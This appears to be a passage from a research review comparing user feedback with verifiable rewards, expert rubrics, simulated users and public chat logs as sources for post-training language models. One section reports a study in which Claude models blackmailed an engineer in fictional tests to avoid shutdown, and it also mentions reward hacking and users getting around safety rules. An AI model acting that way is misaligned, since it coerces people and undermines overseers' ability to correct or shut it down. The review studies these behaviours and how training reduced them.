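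Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to reconcile the two sides by controlling everything the models learned. They pretrained small models on artificial word problems that required two to ten arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved pass@1 on them but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and even on ones with 15 to 20. The training problems had to be hard enough to leave room for improvement but easy enough for the models to solve sometimes.

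The researchers also varied how often a particular setting for the problems appeared in the pretraining data. When the setting made up none or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skills over to it. At 1%, reinforcement learning worked even on the hardest problems. These models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the 1% threshold may not apply to commercial models. But the result suggests why the same feedback could be very useful in one field and useless in another that the pretraining text barely covered.

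*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes another way to reconcile the findings, in which a model's range of solutions first shrinks, as training favours answers that were already likely, and can expand later if training continues long enough. But Chen and colleagues saw nearly the reverse. Most new solutions appeared early and lost solutions accumulated afterwards, so longer training can't be relied on to widen the range again.

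By November 2026, it had become hard to defend the claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that this account cannot explain all the observed gains. It also describes experiments in which models that lacked habits such as checking their work and backtracking improved less from the same training. They improved much more after further pretraining exposed them to those habits. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a base model must already know before reinforcement learning can build on it.

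None of these experiments used feedback from users. An automatic check gives the same result every time and can score millions of attempts, while a user's click is noisy and usually applies to a single answer, so users' ratings are unlikely to expand a model's abilities more than automatic checks do. Self-distillation from users' messages also relies on what the model can already do.

### More pretraining before the same reinforcement learning

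If reinforcement learning builds on what a model already knows, extra pretraining should make it more effective. A comparison Cursor made for Composer 2 suggests that it does. Cursor gave extra pretraining to three copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, increasing the computing power by a constant factor from one copy to the next. Each copy then had a short round of imitation training, followed by reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after the extra pretraining later earned more reward.

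All three copies had the same reinforcement learning, so the extra pretraining probably caused the improvement in reward. But three copies are a small sample, and Cursor did not test whether using the same computing power for more reinforcement learning would have helped more.

Composer 2's scores also don't show whether its improvement over Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor built it from, came from the extra pretraining, the reinforcement learning or both. On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, but Cursor gives no score for a version of Composer 2 with only one of the two kinds of training. The size of the gain also depends on whose score for Kimi K2.5 is used. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming benchmark, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor tested it, but 73.0 according to its developer.

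Cursor also used records of its models at work to find gaps in their knowledge. It looked for moments when an earlier Composer model had to read a library's source code or search the web, and turned them into test questions. The test results helped Cursor choose Kimi K2.5 over other base models. The interaction data was useful here because it showed Cursor which pretrained knowledge to look for.

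### Amodei's view of scaling

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that reinforcement learning now improves with scale in the same way as pretraining, on a wide variety of tasks. Performance is "log-linear" in the length of training, which means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If the first tenfold increase raises a score from 50 to 60, reaching 70 takes a hundred times the original amount of training.

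On such a curve, each further gain costs more than the last. A company that has spent heavily on pretraining and little on reinforcement learning would therefore gain more by spending its next dollar on reinforcement learning, even if pretraining had supplied most of the model's ability. This could help explain why recent progress has come increasingly from post-training. Pretraining could still be improving models, and Amodei says it is.

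Amodei also thinks that pretraining and reinforcement learning both need varied data. The first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and did. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better in the same way as developers move from maths competitions to code and then to many other tasks. Users could help by supplying varied tasks, but in his account the scores used in training can come from automatic checks as well as from people.

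Amodei is less certain about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He says that much of what models learn from checkable tasks already carries over to such work, but that the transfer may be incomplete. Users' judgements would be most valuable for the skills that don't carry over. Amodei gives no figures for the transfer, and as the head of a company that sells these models, he has an interest in the optimistic answer.

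## The case that other sources can replace users

The previous two views differ on how much feedback adds to what a model learned from text. On a third view, post-training adds a great deal, but the feedback doesn't have to come from users. A program can check answers, another AI model can judge them, paid experts can write examples and marking schemes, and simulated users can stand in for customers. If these substitutes are good enough, a company with few customers could train as good a model as a company with a billion.

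### Equal pretraining, unequal ability

Figures from Anthropic support the claim that post-training matters. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text and does not depend on later reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage summarises Kaplan's post in *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a capability index:

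| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1, which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train to reason, scores 15.5 points higher. Part of the gap comes from the extra computation o1 uses for each answer. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Pretraining still matters, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points and neither is a reasoning model.

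Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more ability out of the same computing power, has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says the company used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and far fewer for many of them. His statement appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

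This is evidence against the idea that models improve mainly because companies train them on more text with more processors, but it provides little evidence about which data helped. Better-chosen text, harder practice problems and more accurate feedback can all produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing, so a comparison based on computing alone would count them all as algorithmic progress. Such a comparison could not show how much a company had learned from its users.

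The effects of methods and computing are also hard to separate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Someone who tried it only on small runs would miss most of the benefit.

The timing of recent progress points more directly to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Its later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. According to a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed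 in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The comment suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. If so, a company did not need the most users to get the boost, because ChatGPT was already far more popular than Claude in both years. But companies change many things at once, so timing alone cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

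### Scores from a program

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known example of learning from verifiable rewards. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any example solutions. The model tried maths and programming problems and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as Science News explains in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. A program compared maths answers with the known ones and ran the code. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model also earned a reward for using the required format.

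DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. The scoring program needs only the correct final answer, so it can reward a solution that no person would have thought of, but it can also reward faulty reasoning that reaches the right number.

The model started at 15.6% on problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students. Nature Asia gives the final scores as 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for the finished R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports the company's account that the model developed strategies such as checking its own work without following human examples, although its pretraining text must have included many examples of people checking their work.

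R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several further training stages meant to fix this. DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for keeping to one language. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, including writing and other tasks without a single right answer. A last round of reinforcement learning used preference rewards to make the model more helpful and less harmful. These stages added only two points to the maths score, because the automatic checks had already supplied nearly all of R1's ability in competition maths, though they could not make its answers pleasant to read.

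By 2026, results in both fields had gone far beyond school competitions. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came with a computer-checked proof. The check establishes that the result is correct, but not how the model learned to find it. Automatic checking is useful for such problems even after training, because many agents can try different approaches while a program rejects every invalid proof.

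Cursor trained Composer 2 by reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, and the model scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. Cursor rewarded solutions for being correct, being short and following good engineering practice, and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. During training, the model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor's staff sometimes had to add new rewards to deal with such behaviour. People therefore still decided what counted as good work, but they were engineers rather than users.

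A check is also only as reliable as its test, because a model trained against a faulty test would learn to give the answers that the test wrongly rewards. Developers long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests, to compare coding models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the correct fixes from memory. The Chinese technology outlet 硅星人 reports in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) that 59.4% of 138 problems selected for inspection had substantial faults.

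### Judgements from another model

For questions without an answer key, a developer can write down its standards and have a model apply them. Anthropic introduced this approach, called Constitutional AI, in December 2022. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on the rewrites. Next, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and Anthropic uses its choices to train the reward model for reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's tests, crowd workers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on people's judgements of harm. But Anthropic still used human preferences to teach helpfulness.

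Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) applied written principles to a more serious problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues traced the behaviour mainly to the data used to teach good conduct, most of which came from ordinary chats where the model had no tools and could not act alone. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, where stories about AI often end badly.

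Training the model on about 10,000 examples of similar scenarios in which it behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for preference training worked even less well. When the examples also contained careful reasoning about why the model should refuse, misconduct fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

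Kutasov and colleagues got the same result from 3 million tokens of a quite different kind, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4, the model being trained, wrote this data itself. It invented dilemmas based on sections of Anthropic's constitution, answered them, and then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section more closely. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19% instead of 1%. The constitution was the only outside ingredient, so the model evidently already had the required understanding but did not act on it.

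The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Users could hardly have provided this training signal. Few of them ever see a model in a situation where it might commit blackmail, and their thumbs-up would not teach it the reasons for refusing. But someone first had to write those reasons down, and Anthropic could do so because it had set the standard itself. The tests covered a limited set of scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards. The tests also measured misconduct, so they provide little evidence about whether the model had become more helpful.

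### Paid experts

Software is unusual in having so many automatic tests. No program can decide whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. The feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) on 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars having professionals write tests for such work. A copywriter, identified by the pseudonym Katya, joined hundreds of others on a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data. They wrote questions users might ask and an ideal answer to each, then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours.

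Suppose a lawyer writes a question about a lease, along with a ten-point marking scheme. An answer earns five points for stating that the notice period is illegal, three for calculating the deposit correctly and two for using plain English. An answer in plain English that states the notice period is illegal but miscalculates the deposit would score seven. The lawyer's work is expensive, but the developer can reuse it, because a grading model can apply the scheme to any number of attempts.

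PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. Katya's first advertisement offered copywriting from $45 an hour. There is no reliable figure for the size of the whole market, but Mercor's finances give some idea. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to 茄子's (2026) summary of The Information's reporting, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors had put another $750 million into Mercor at a valuation of $20 billion.

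Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million for the half-year. The company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that was true throughout the period, they earned an average of about $525 a week, little more than the lawyers' hourly rate. Most must therefore work at much lower rates or only occasionally.

Companies with hundreds of millions of users would not spend this much if free feedback gave them everything they needed. But experts cannot fully replace users. Katya's next assignment was to assess a chatbot's conversations with what appeared to be real users, many of them practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. 硅星人 reports that model developers in China also buy records of users' behaviour, at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $450) each. Developers now measure how much each purchase improves their models, and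 have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

Written criteria cover only part of the economy so far. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 American occupations had a task with at least five prompts in the public benchmarks it examined. Mercor profits from filling such gaps, and the count leaves out private marking schemes, so actual coverage is probably higher. Experts also face competition from automatic checks. In July 2026, Mercor announced it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated software environments where models can practise without a human marker.

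### Simulated users

Most developers create a simulated user by prompting a model to play one. The prompt gives the model a goal, such as getting a text shortened, and tells it to behave like a person. This needs no human data, but models tend to play polite, well-organised users. A developer can make the simulation more realistic by starting from a real person's first message or by adding a personality trait, such as impatience. The alternative is to fine-tune a model on the user's side of real conversations, so it learns to write the next message a person would send.

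Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the difference matters to real people. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of the same small assistant, each with a different simulated user. Two other models, which could see the simulated user's hidden goal, scored every conversation. The assistant had to work out the goal itself. Then 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants at a time, and chose the better reply at each turn.

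People preferred the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing simulator to the original assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator fitted to WildChat users 58.1% of the time. The first assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with the simulator it had trained on, but 72.9 with the more realistic one. Basing the role-playing simulator on a stronger model gave no significant improvement, whereas using a larger version of the fitted simulator produced a better assistant.

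Simulators also fall short in direct comparisons with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 problems to an AI customer service agent for an airline or a shop. They used an index from 0 to 100 to measure how closely the simulators matched people in style, behaviour, task outcomes and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Only 1% of messages from a simulator based on GPT-4o were short, compared with 29% of people's. Nearly half of the simulator's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

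Practising with simulated customers is easier for an agent than helping people. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems that people brought, but up to 77.8% with simulators. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations, and it rated the agent as far more humanlike than people did. Four simulators that other researchers had trained specifically to behave like users did no better than the best general models, perhaps because they were bad at following the instructions for each problem. Fitting a simulator to real conversations helped in the writing experiment, but doesn't guarantee a realistic customer in every setting. The people in the customer service study were also playing a part, since none of them had a real flight to change.

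These results partly support Jackson and colleagues' objection that simulating a person introduces errors. But the writing experiment shows that imperfect simulators can improve an assistant for real people if the simulators learned from real conversations.

### A proof, a bug fix and a letter of condolence

Supporters of learning from users can reply that substitutes work when someone can check success or write it down, but fail when only the user knows what she wanted. The customer service study gives some support for this. Its benchmark automatically compares the final database with the expected result. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from known faults in the benchmark, but the check also doesn't measure whether a customer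 got what she needed in another way.

The strength of the reply depends on the task. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step to be valid. Once the theorem is in a formal language, a program can check that better than she can, so her rating would add almost nothing to what the model learns about validity. She still has to check that the formal statement means what she intended. She may also want a proof she can understand, and R1-Zero's muddled solutions show that rewarding correctness does not ensure this.

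Bug fixes are mostly checkable too. In one of Cursor's test tasks, the model must investigate why a job that succeeded on its second and third attempts still ended with an error. The cause is in a tool that translates the code. A test can confirm that the false error has gone, but another test would be needed to check that the model preserved any odd behaviour that another team relies on. Users' corrections could reveal such expectations, and so could a good set of tests. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, more realistic simulated users gave no measurable advantage in coding or maths, where the assistant's success depended mainly on solving the problem.

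Suppose a woman asks for a letter of condolence to a friend whose father has died. An expert could write sensible criteria for the letter, such as using the father's name, avoiding clichés and offering practical help. A model trained on these criteria might write a warm paragraph about how close the friend and his father had been. But the woman knows that the two had not spoken for ten years, which no expert, grading model or simulated user could have told the model.

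Training on her correction would not help much either, because the next user's friend will have a different father. The model needs this information while it is writing her letter, and training can at most teach it to ask about the relationship or avoid guessing. A model could learn that general habit from many users' corrections, but a simulator might teach it too. No study has tested condolence letters, but Suh and colleagues found that realistic simulated users helped most with creative writing. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with them met 12.9 percentage points more of the criteria for creative writing than the one trained with role-players, and 10.2 points more for editing.

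Those simulated users had learned from people's conversations with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024, and they improved one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A developer can therefore benefit from another company's users. But someone had to collect those conversations, and people will respond differently as assistants improve. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulated users repeatedly, which would require a continuing supply of new conversations.

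## Do models improve when trained on public conversation logs?

The simulated users that helped most with creative writing had learned from chats that people agreed to share. Two collections of such chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, are public, and each has about a million conversations. Researchers outside the AI companies can use them to train models on real users' messages and measure what changes. In most of their experiments, the models followed instructions better and scored higher with an automatic judge. The models' knowledge hardly changed, and some ways of using the users' feedback made them worse.

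### Who is in the logs

WildChat's creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in return for their conversations, which are mostly about everyday tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. Many visitors wanted to test the models rather than get something done. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes the LMSYS conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and badly defined tasks. Vicuna-13B, an early open model, answered in 54% of them.

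Neither collection represents the people who use AI today. Anyone with confidential work had good reason to avoid them, so the logs probably contain little of the professional judgement that companies most want. Jin and colleagues also found no public dataset of real people working through hard reasoning problems with a model. Some of WildChat's heaviest users may be programs. Jin and colleagues dropped everyone with more than 100 conversations because programs had often generated their instructions. They also dropped users with fewer than three conversations and all prompts that weren't in English. After further filtering, one of their two methods learned from only 1,268 users.

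Most of the later experiments use WildFeedback or WildFB, two subsets of WildChat. WildFeedback keeps conversations in which users seemed satisfied or dissatisfied, and Peng and colleagues built WildFB for their WildReward model. Because the experiments share many users and old ChatGPT answers, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had collected its own data.

### What a complaint adds

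In an early attempt in 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to search LMSYS-Chat-1M for praise and complaints, and found some in about 30% of conversations. They then trained models to write more answers like the praised ones and fewer like the criticised ones, and reported improvements over their baselines.

Liu and colleagues tried the same approach and got weaker results. They used KTO, a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer, and compared it with having Vicuna-7B imitate new answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4 judged the results on two tests. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions written by people, with scores up to 10, while WildBench uses longer and harder requests from the same source as WildChat. After training on WildChat, Vicuna-7B scored:

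| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to those requests, written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training only on whether feedback was positive or negative lowered the WildBench score, which fell further, to 21.3, when the data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M. One reason is that users sometimes praise bad behaviour. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M many came from users who were pleased to have got around the model's safety rules.

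Among these WildChat runs, using the content of the complaints gave Vicuna its best score on the short questions and its worst on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way learns to guess at unspoken wishes, which hurts its answers when the request already states what the user wants. Another possible reason is that many complaints were about mistakes GPT-4o-mini would not have made. When a reward model compared GPT-4o-mini's answers, those written with the complaint beat those written from scratch only 48% of the time, even though the reward model was also given the complaint.

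Learning from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, helped much more than the feedback did. Mistral-7B, the other model in the study, scored −19.0 on WildBench before this training. Training it to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers to random WildChat requests, without any feedback, raised its score to 56.2. When the answers took users' complaints into account, the score reached only 31.8.

Finding the feedback was also difficult. On conversations that the researchers had labelled entirely by hand, their automatic classifier found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. A training set built this way therefore misses most of the feedback and includes many messages without any.

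Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite its own answers instead of using a stronger teacher. They also repeated the training without showing the model the users' complaints, which is the most useful control in this research. In their other method, a ready-made reward model ranks answers using a profile of the user's tastes, and the control leaves out the profile.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Predicted user verdict |
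|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 34.7 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 35.2 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Ranked answers without the profile | 77.0 | 64.4 | 47.9 |
| Ranked answers with the profile | 77.9 | 64.3 | 51.3 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are general tests in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The AlpacaEval figures correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. For the predicted verdict, OpenAI's o3 model predicted from a user's earlier conversations whether that user would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original.

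Rewriting without the complaints raised the AlpacaEval score and the predicted verdict by 13.8 points each. Including the complaints added another 0.5 points on AlpacaEval and 5.7 on the predicted verdict, so they did almost nothing to improve answers for a general audience but noticeably helped fit an answer to a particular person. The reward model contributed most to the very high AlpacaEval scores in the last two rows. It had learned from other people's preferences, while WildChat's users supplied the requests.

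Ten people also compared the models' answers. They preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. This confirms that human readers saw an improvement, but it doesn't show how much of it came from the complaints rather than the other training.

Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users, so the range of users matters as well as the amount of data. Filtering mattered even more, raising the gain in the user-based evaluation from 2.5 points to 23.4.

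Jin and colleagues also report that the average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 in an experiment with simulated users who pointed out faulty steps in mathematical solutions. Human annotators had located the errors, so the experiment shows that hints about where a mistake lies can be useful training data, but not that real users' logs contain enough of them.

### Learning from answers that disappointed

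*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models on user complaints because they outnumber praise. In its data, GPT-4 had classified users as dissatisfied in 12% of 88,920 conversations and satisfied in 5%. For each request that led to dissatisfaction, the model being trained writes a new answer with the complaint in its prompt. DPO then trains the model to favor the new answer over ChatGPT's original. After each round, the updated model writes new answers for the next.

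The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The smaller model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and the larger one's from 55.1 to 58.4. Their AlpacaEval win rates rose by up to 9 and 12 percentage points, respectively. Both models did better than with two rival methods. One of those methods treated the ChatGPT answers that users had approved of as the preferred ones, and it lowered the smaller model's WildBench score to 37.9 in two rounds. It did even more damage on a synthetic dataset, so the users' approval was not the only problem.

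The improvement under DRIFT may not depend much on what the users wrote. When Wang and colleagues hid the complaint from the model while it wrote its new answer, performance fell only slightly, as in Jin and colleagues' control. In that setup, the complaint only determines which old answers to reject. Rejecting randomly chosen ChatGPT answers could also help if Qwen2.5 writes better answers to most requests than the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which it may. The main comparisons do not include random rejection as a control.

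Before the main training, Wang and colleagues trained the models on 491 conversations in which a dissatisfied user became satisfied after a revision. These alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 39.7 to 42.1. The full method, which used about 11,000 conversations, raised it only slightly further, to 42.7. On WildBench, the 491 conversations made almost no difference, and most of the gain came from the main training.

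The most detailed test of learning from follow-up messages is by Kleine Buening and colleagues. They applied self-distillation, which adjusts each token of an answer according to how the user's next message changes its probability, to the WildFeedback conversations. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations ended after a single answer and so contained no reaction. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 interactions. The researchers trained four models and tested each before and after:

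| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after imitation training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

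IFEval uses programs to check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions that require knowledge and reasoning. The hard prompts in Arena-Hard are mostly about maths and coding.

Qwen3-8B improved on every test, which is good evidence that models can learn from ordinary conversations. But most of the gains are small. The 1.1-point gain on IFEval amounts to six more of the test's 541 prompts. The 0.8-point gain on MMLU-Pro could be partly luck, because a score near 63% on its roughly 12,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, the largest gain in the table, but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts, perhaps because smaller models interpret users' messages less reliably.

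The users' messages are the most likely source of the gains, since copying ChatGPT's answers did not produce them. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the same conversations halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9, and lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2. Training a copy of the model with the users' messages shuffled between conversations would have tested this more directly.

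WildFeedback contains about 3% of WildChat's conversations, chosen because they include feedback. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval rather than 2.6, and lost 0.6 points on hard prompts. Unfiltered logs can therefore still help, but filtering them for feedback produces larger gains from the same amount of training.

### Which feedback to learn from

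Sorting whole conversations doesn't separate the different kinds of feedback within a single message. Suppose a user asks for a 100-word summary of her lease, then replies that the summary is twice that length, that bullet points would be nice, and that she also needs a packing list. The model should always respect the word limit and use bullet points only sometimes, but it can learn nothing about lease summaries from her request for a packing list.

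*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., August 2026) tested a method that makes these distinctions. The model divides each message into parts and classifies each part as a requirement of the original task, an optional refinement or neither. Requirements change the model's default behaviour through self-distillation. Optional refinements train a separate add-on that checks whether a finished answer needs an edit. In 15,000 interactions from WildFB, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts as requirements, 43% as optional and 38% as neither.

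The other model Li and colleagues tested, Ministral3-14B, gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while its MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.1. When they also let the optional refinements change the default behaviour, about half the IFEval gain and two thirds of the AlpacaEval gain disappeared. So some of the mixed results in earlier work may come from applying one user's preference to everyone. Yet on new requests from WildFB, the share of answers that a reward model preferred to ChatGPT's rose by only 1.1 points.

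Li and colleagues also measured how much of the feedback a model could use. They had another model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant and specific, identified a problem, and suggested what to do. The feedback met all four conditions on 50% of tasks in the WildFB data, compared with 97% in a benchmark with simulated users. The gap was almost as wide after the researchers matched the two sets by type of task. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate what a company can learn from the same number of real conversations.

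They also tested Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation method on that benchmark. Qwen3-8B's score barely changed, from 49.2 to 49.6, and Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.8 to 48.7. But they trained only a small adapter, at the original experiment's very low learning rate, so the training may have been too weak to show what the method can do.

All these experiments train a model once or for a few rounds. A company learning from its users would train repeatedly, and small errors could build up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) tested repeated training with very small Qwen3 models. Each day, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks in a simulated online shop with simulated shoppers, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Public logs, including WildFB and WildFeedback, helped train a separate model that read the shoppers'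 reactions.

When attempts were judged by their true outcomes, the shopping model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 in a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it averaged 55 after a week and 27 after two. Judging attempts by shoppers' reactions caused a different problem. Some shoppers gave up and politely thanked the assistant for trying, and an early version of the judge counted their thanks as approval. Three of the five runs with that version collapsed after the first night because the model had learned from failed purchases.

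Kongsilp then built a version whose judge first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the runs with the true outcome. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although failures made up at most 10% of what they learned from. The judge accepted only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp did not establish whether this small number caused the decline.

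Clear user feedback can also be wrong. In a simulated customer service job, customers could not see the database that showed whether the agent had done what they asked, so they thanked it for tasks it had failed. Of the conversations that the judge accepted, 80% were failures. A model with 1.7 billion parameters that learned from this feedback went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4% in 30 days. Models that learned from the true outcome also got worse, falling to 13%, so bad feedback explains only part of the drop.

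These models are tiny, and the shopping model learned almost nothing except how to complete a purchase, so a larger model might not decay in the same way. But the same problem exists in public logs. WildChat contains messages from people thanking the model for medical, legal and technical answers, with no record of whether those answers were right.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments' results differ partly because they use the answers in the logs differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Vicuna generated those answers in 2023, and newer models get worse when trained to imitate them, as Qwen3-4B did. Wang and colleagues got gains by using them as examples of what to avoid. Jin and colleagues replaced them with Llama's own answers. A company with fresh conversations would not have to work around outdated answers, so public logs may understate how much its own logs could improve a model.

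Automatic judges probably bias the results in the opposite direction, because they tend to favour long answers and some of the training made answers longer. After one round of training, the AlpacaEval win rate of Wang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model rose by 12.1 points, but by only 1.8 points when corrected for length. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, showing the model the complaint raised the uncorrected score by 7.5 points, from 31.0 to 38.5, but the corrected score by only 0.5, from 34.7 to 35.2.

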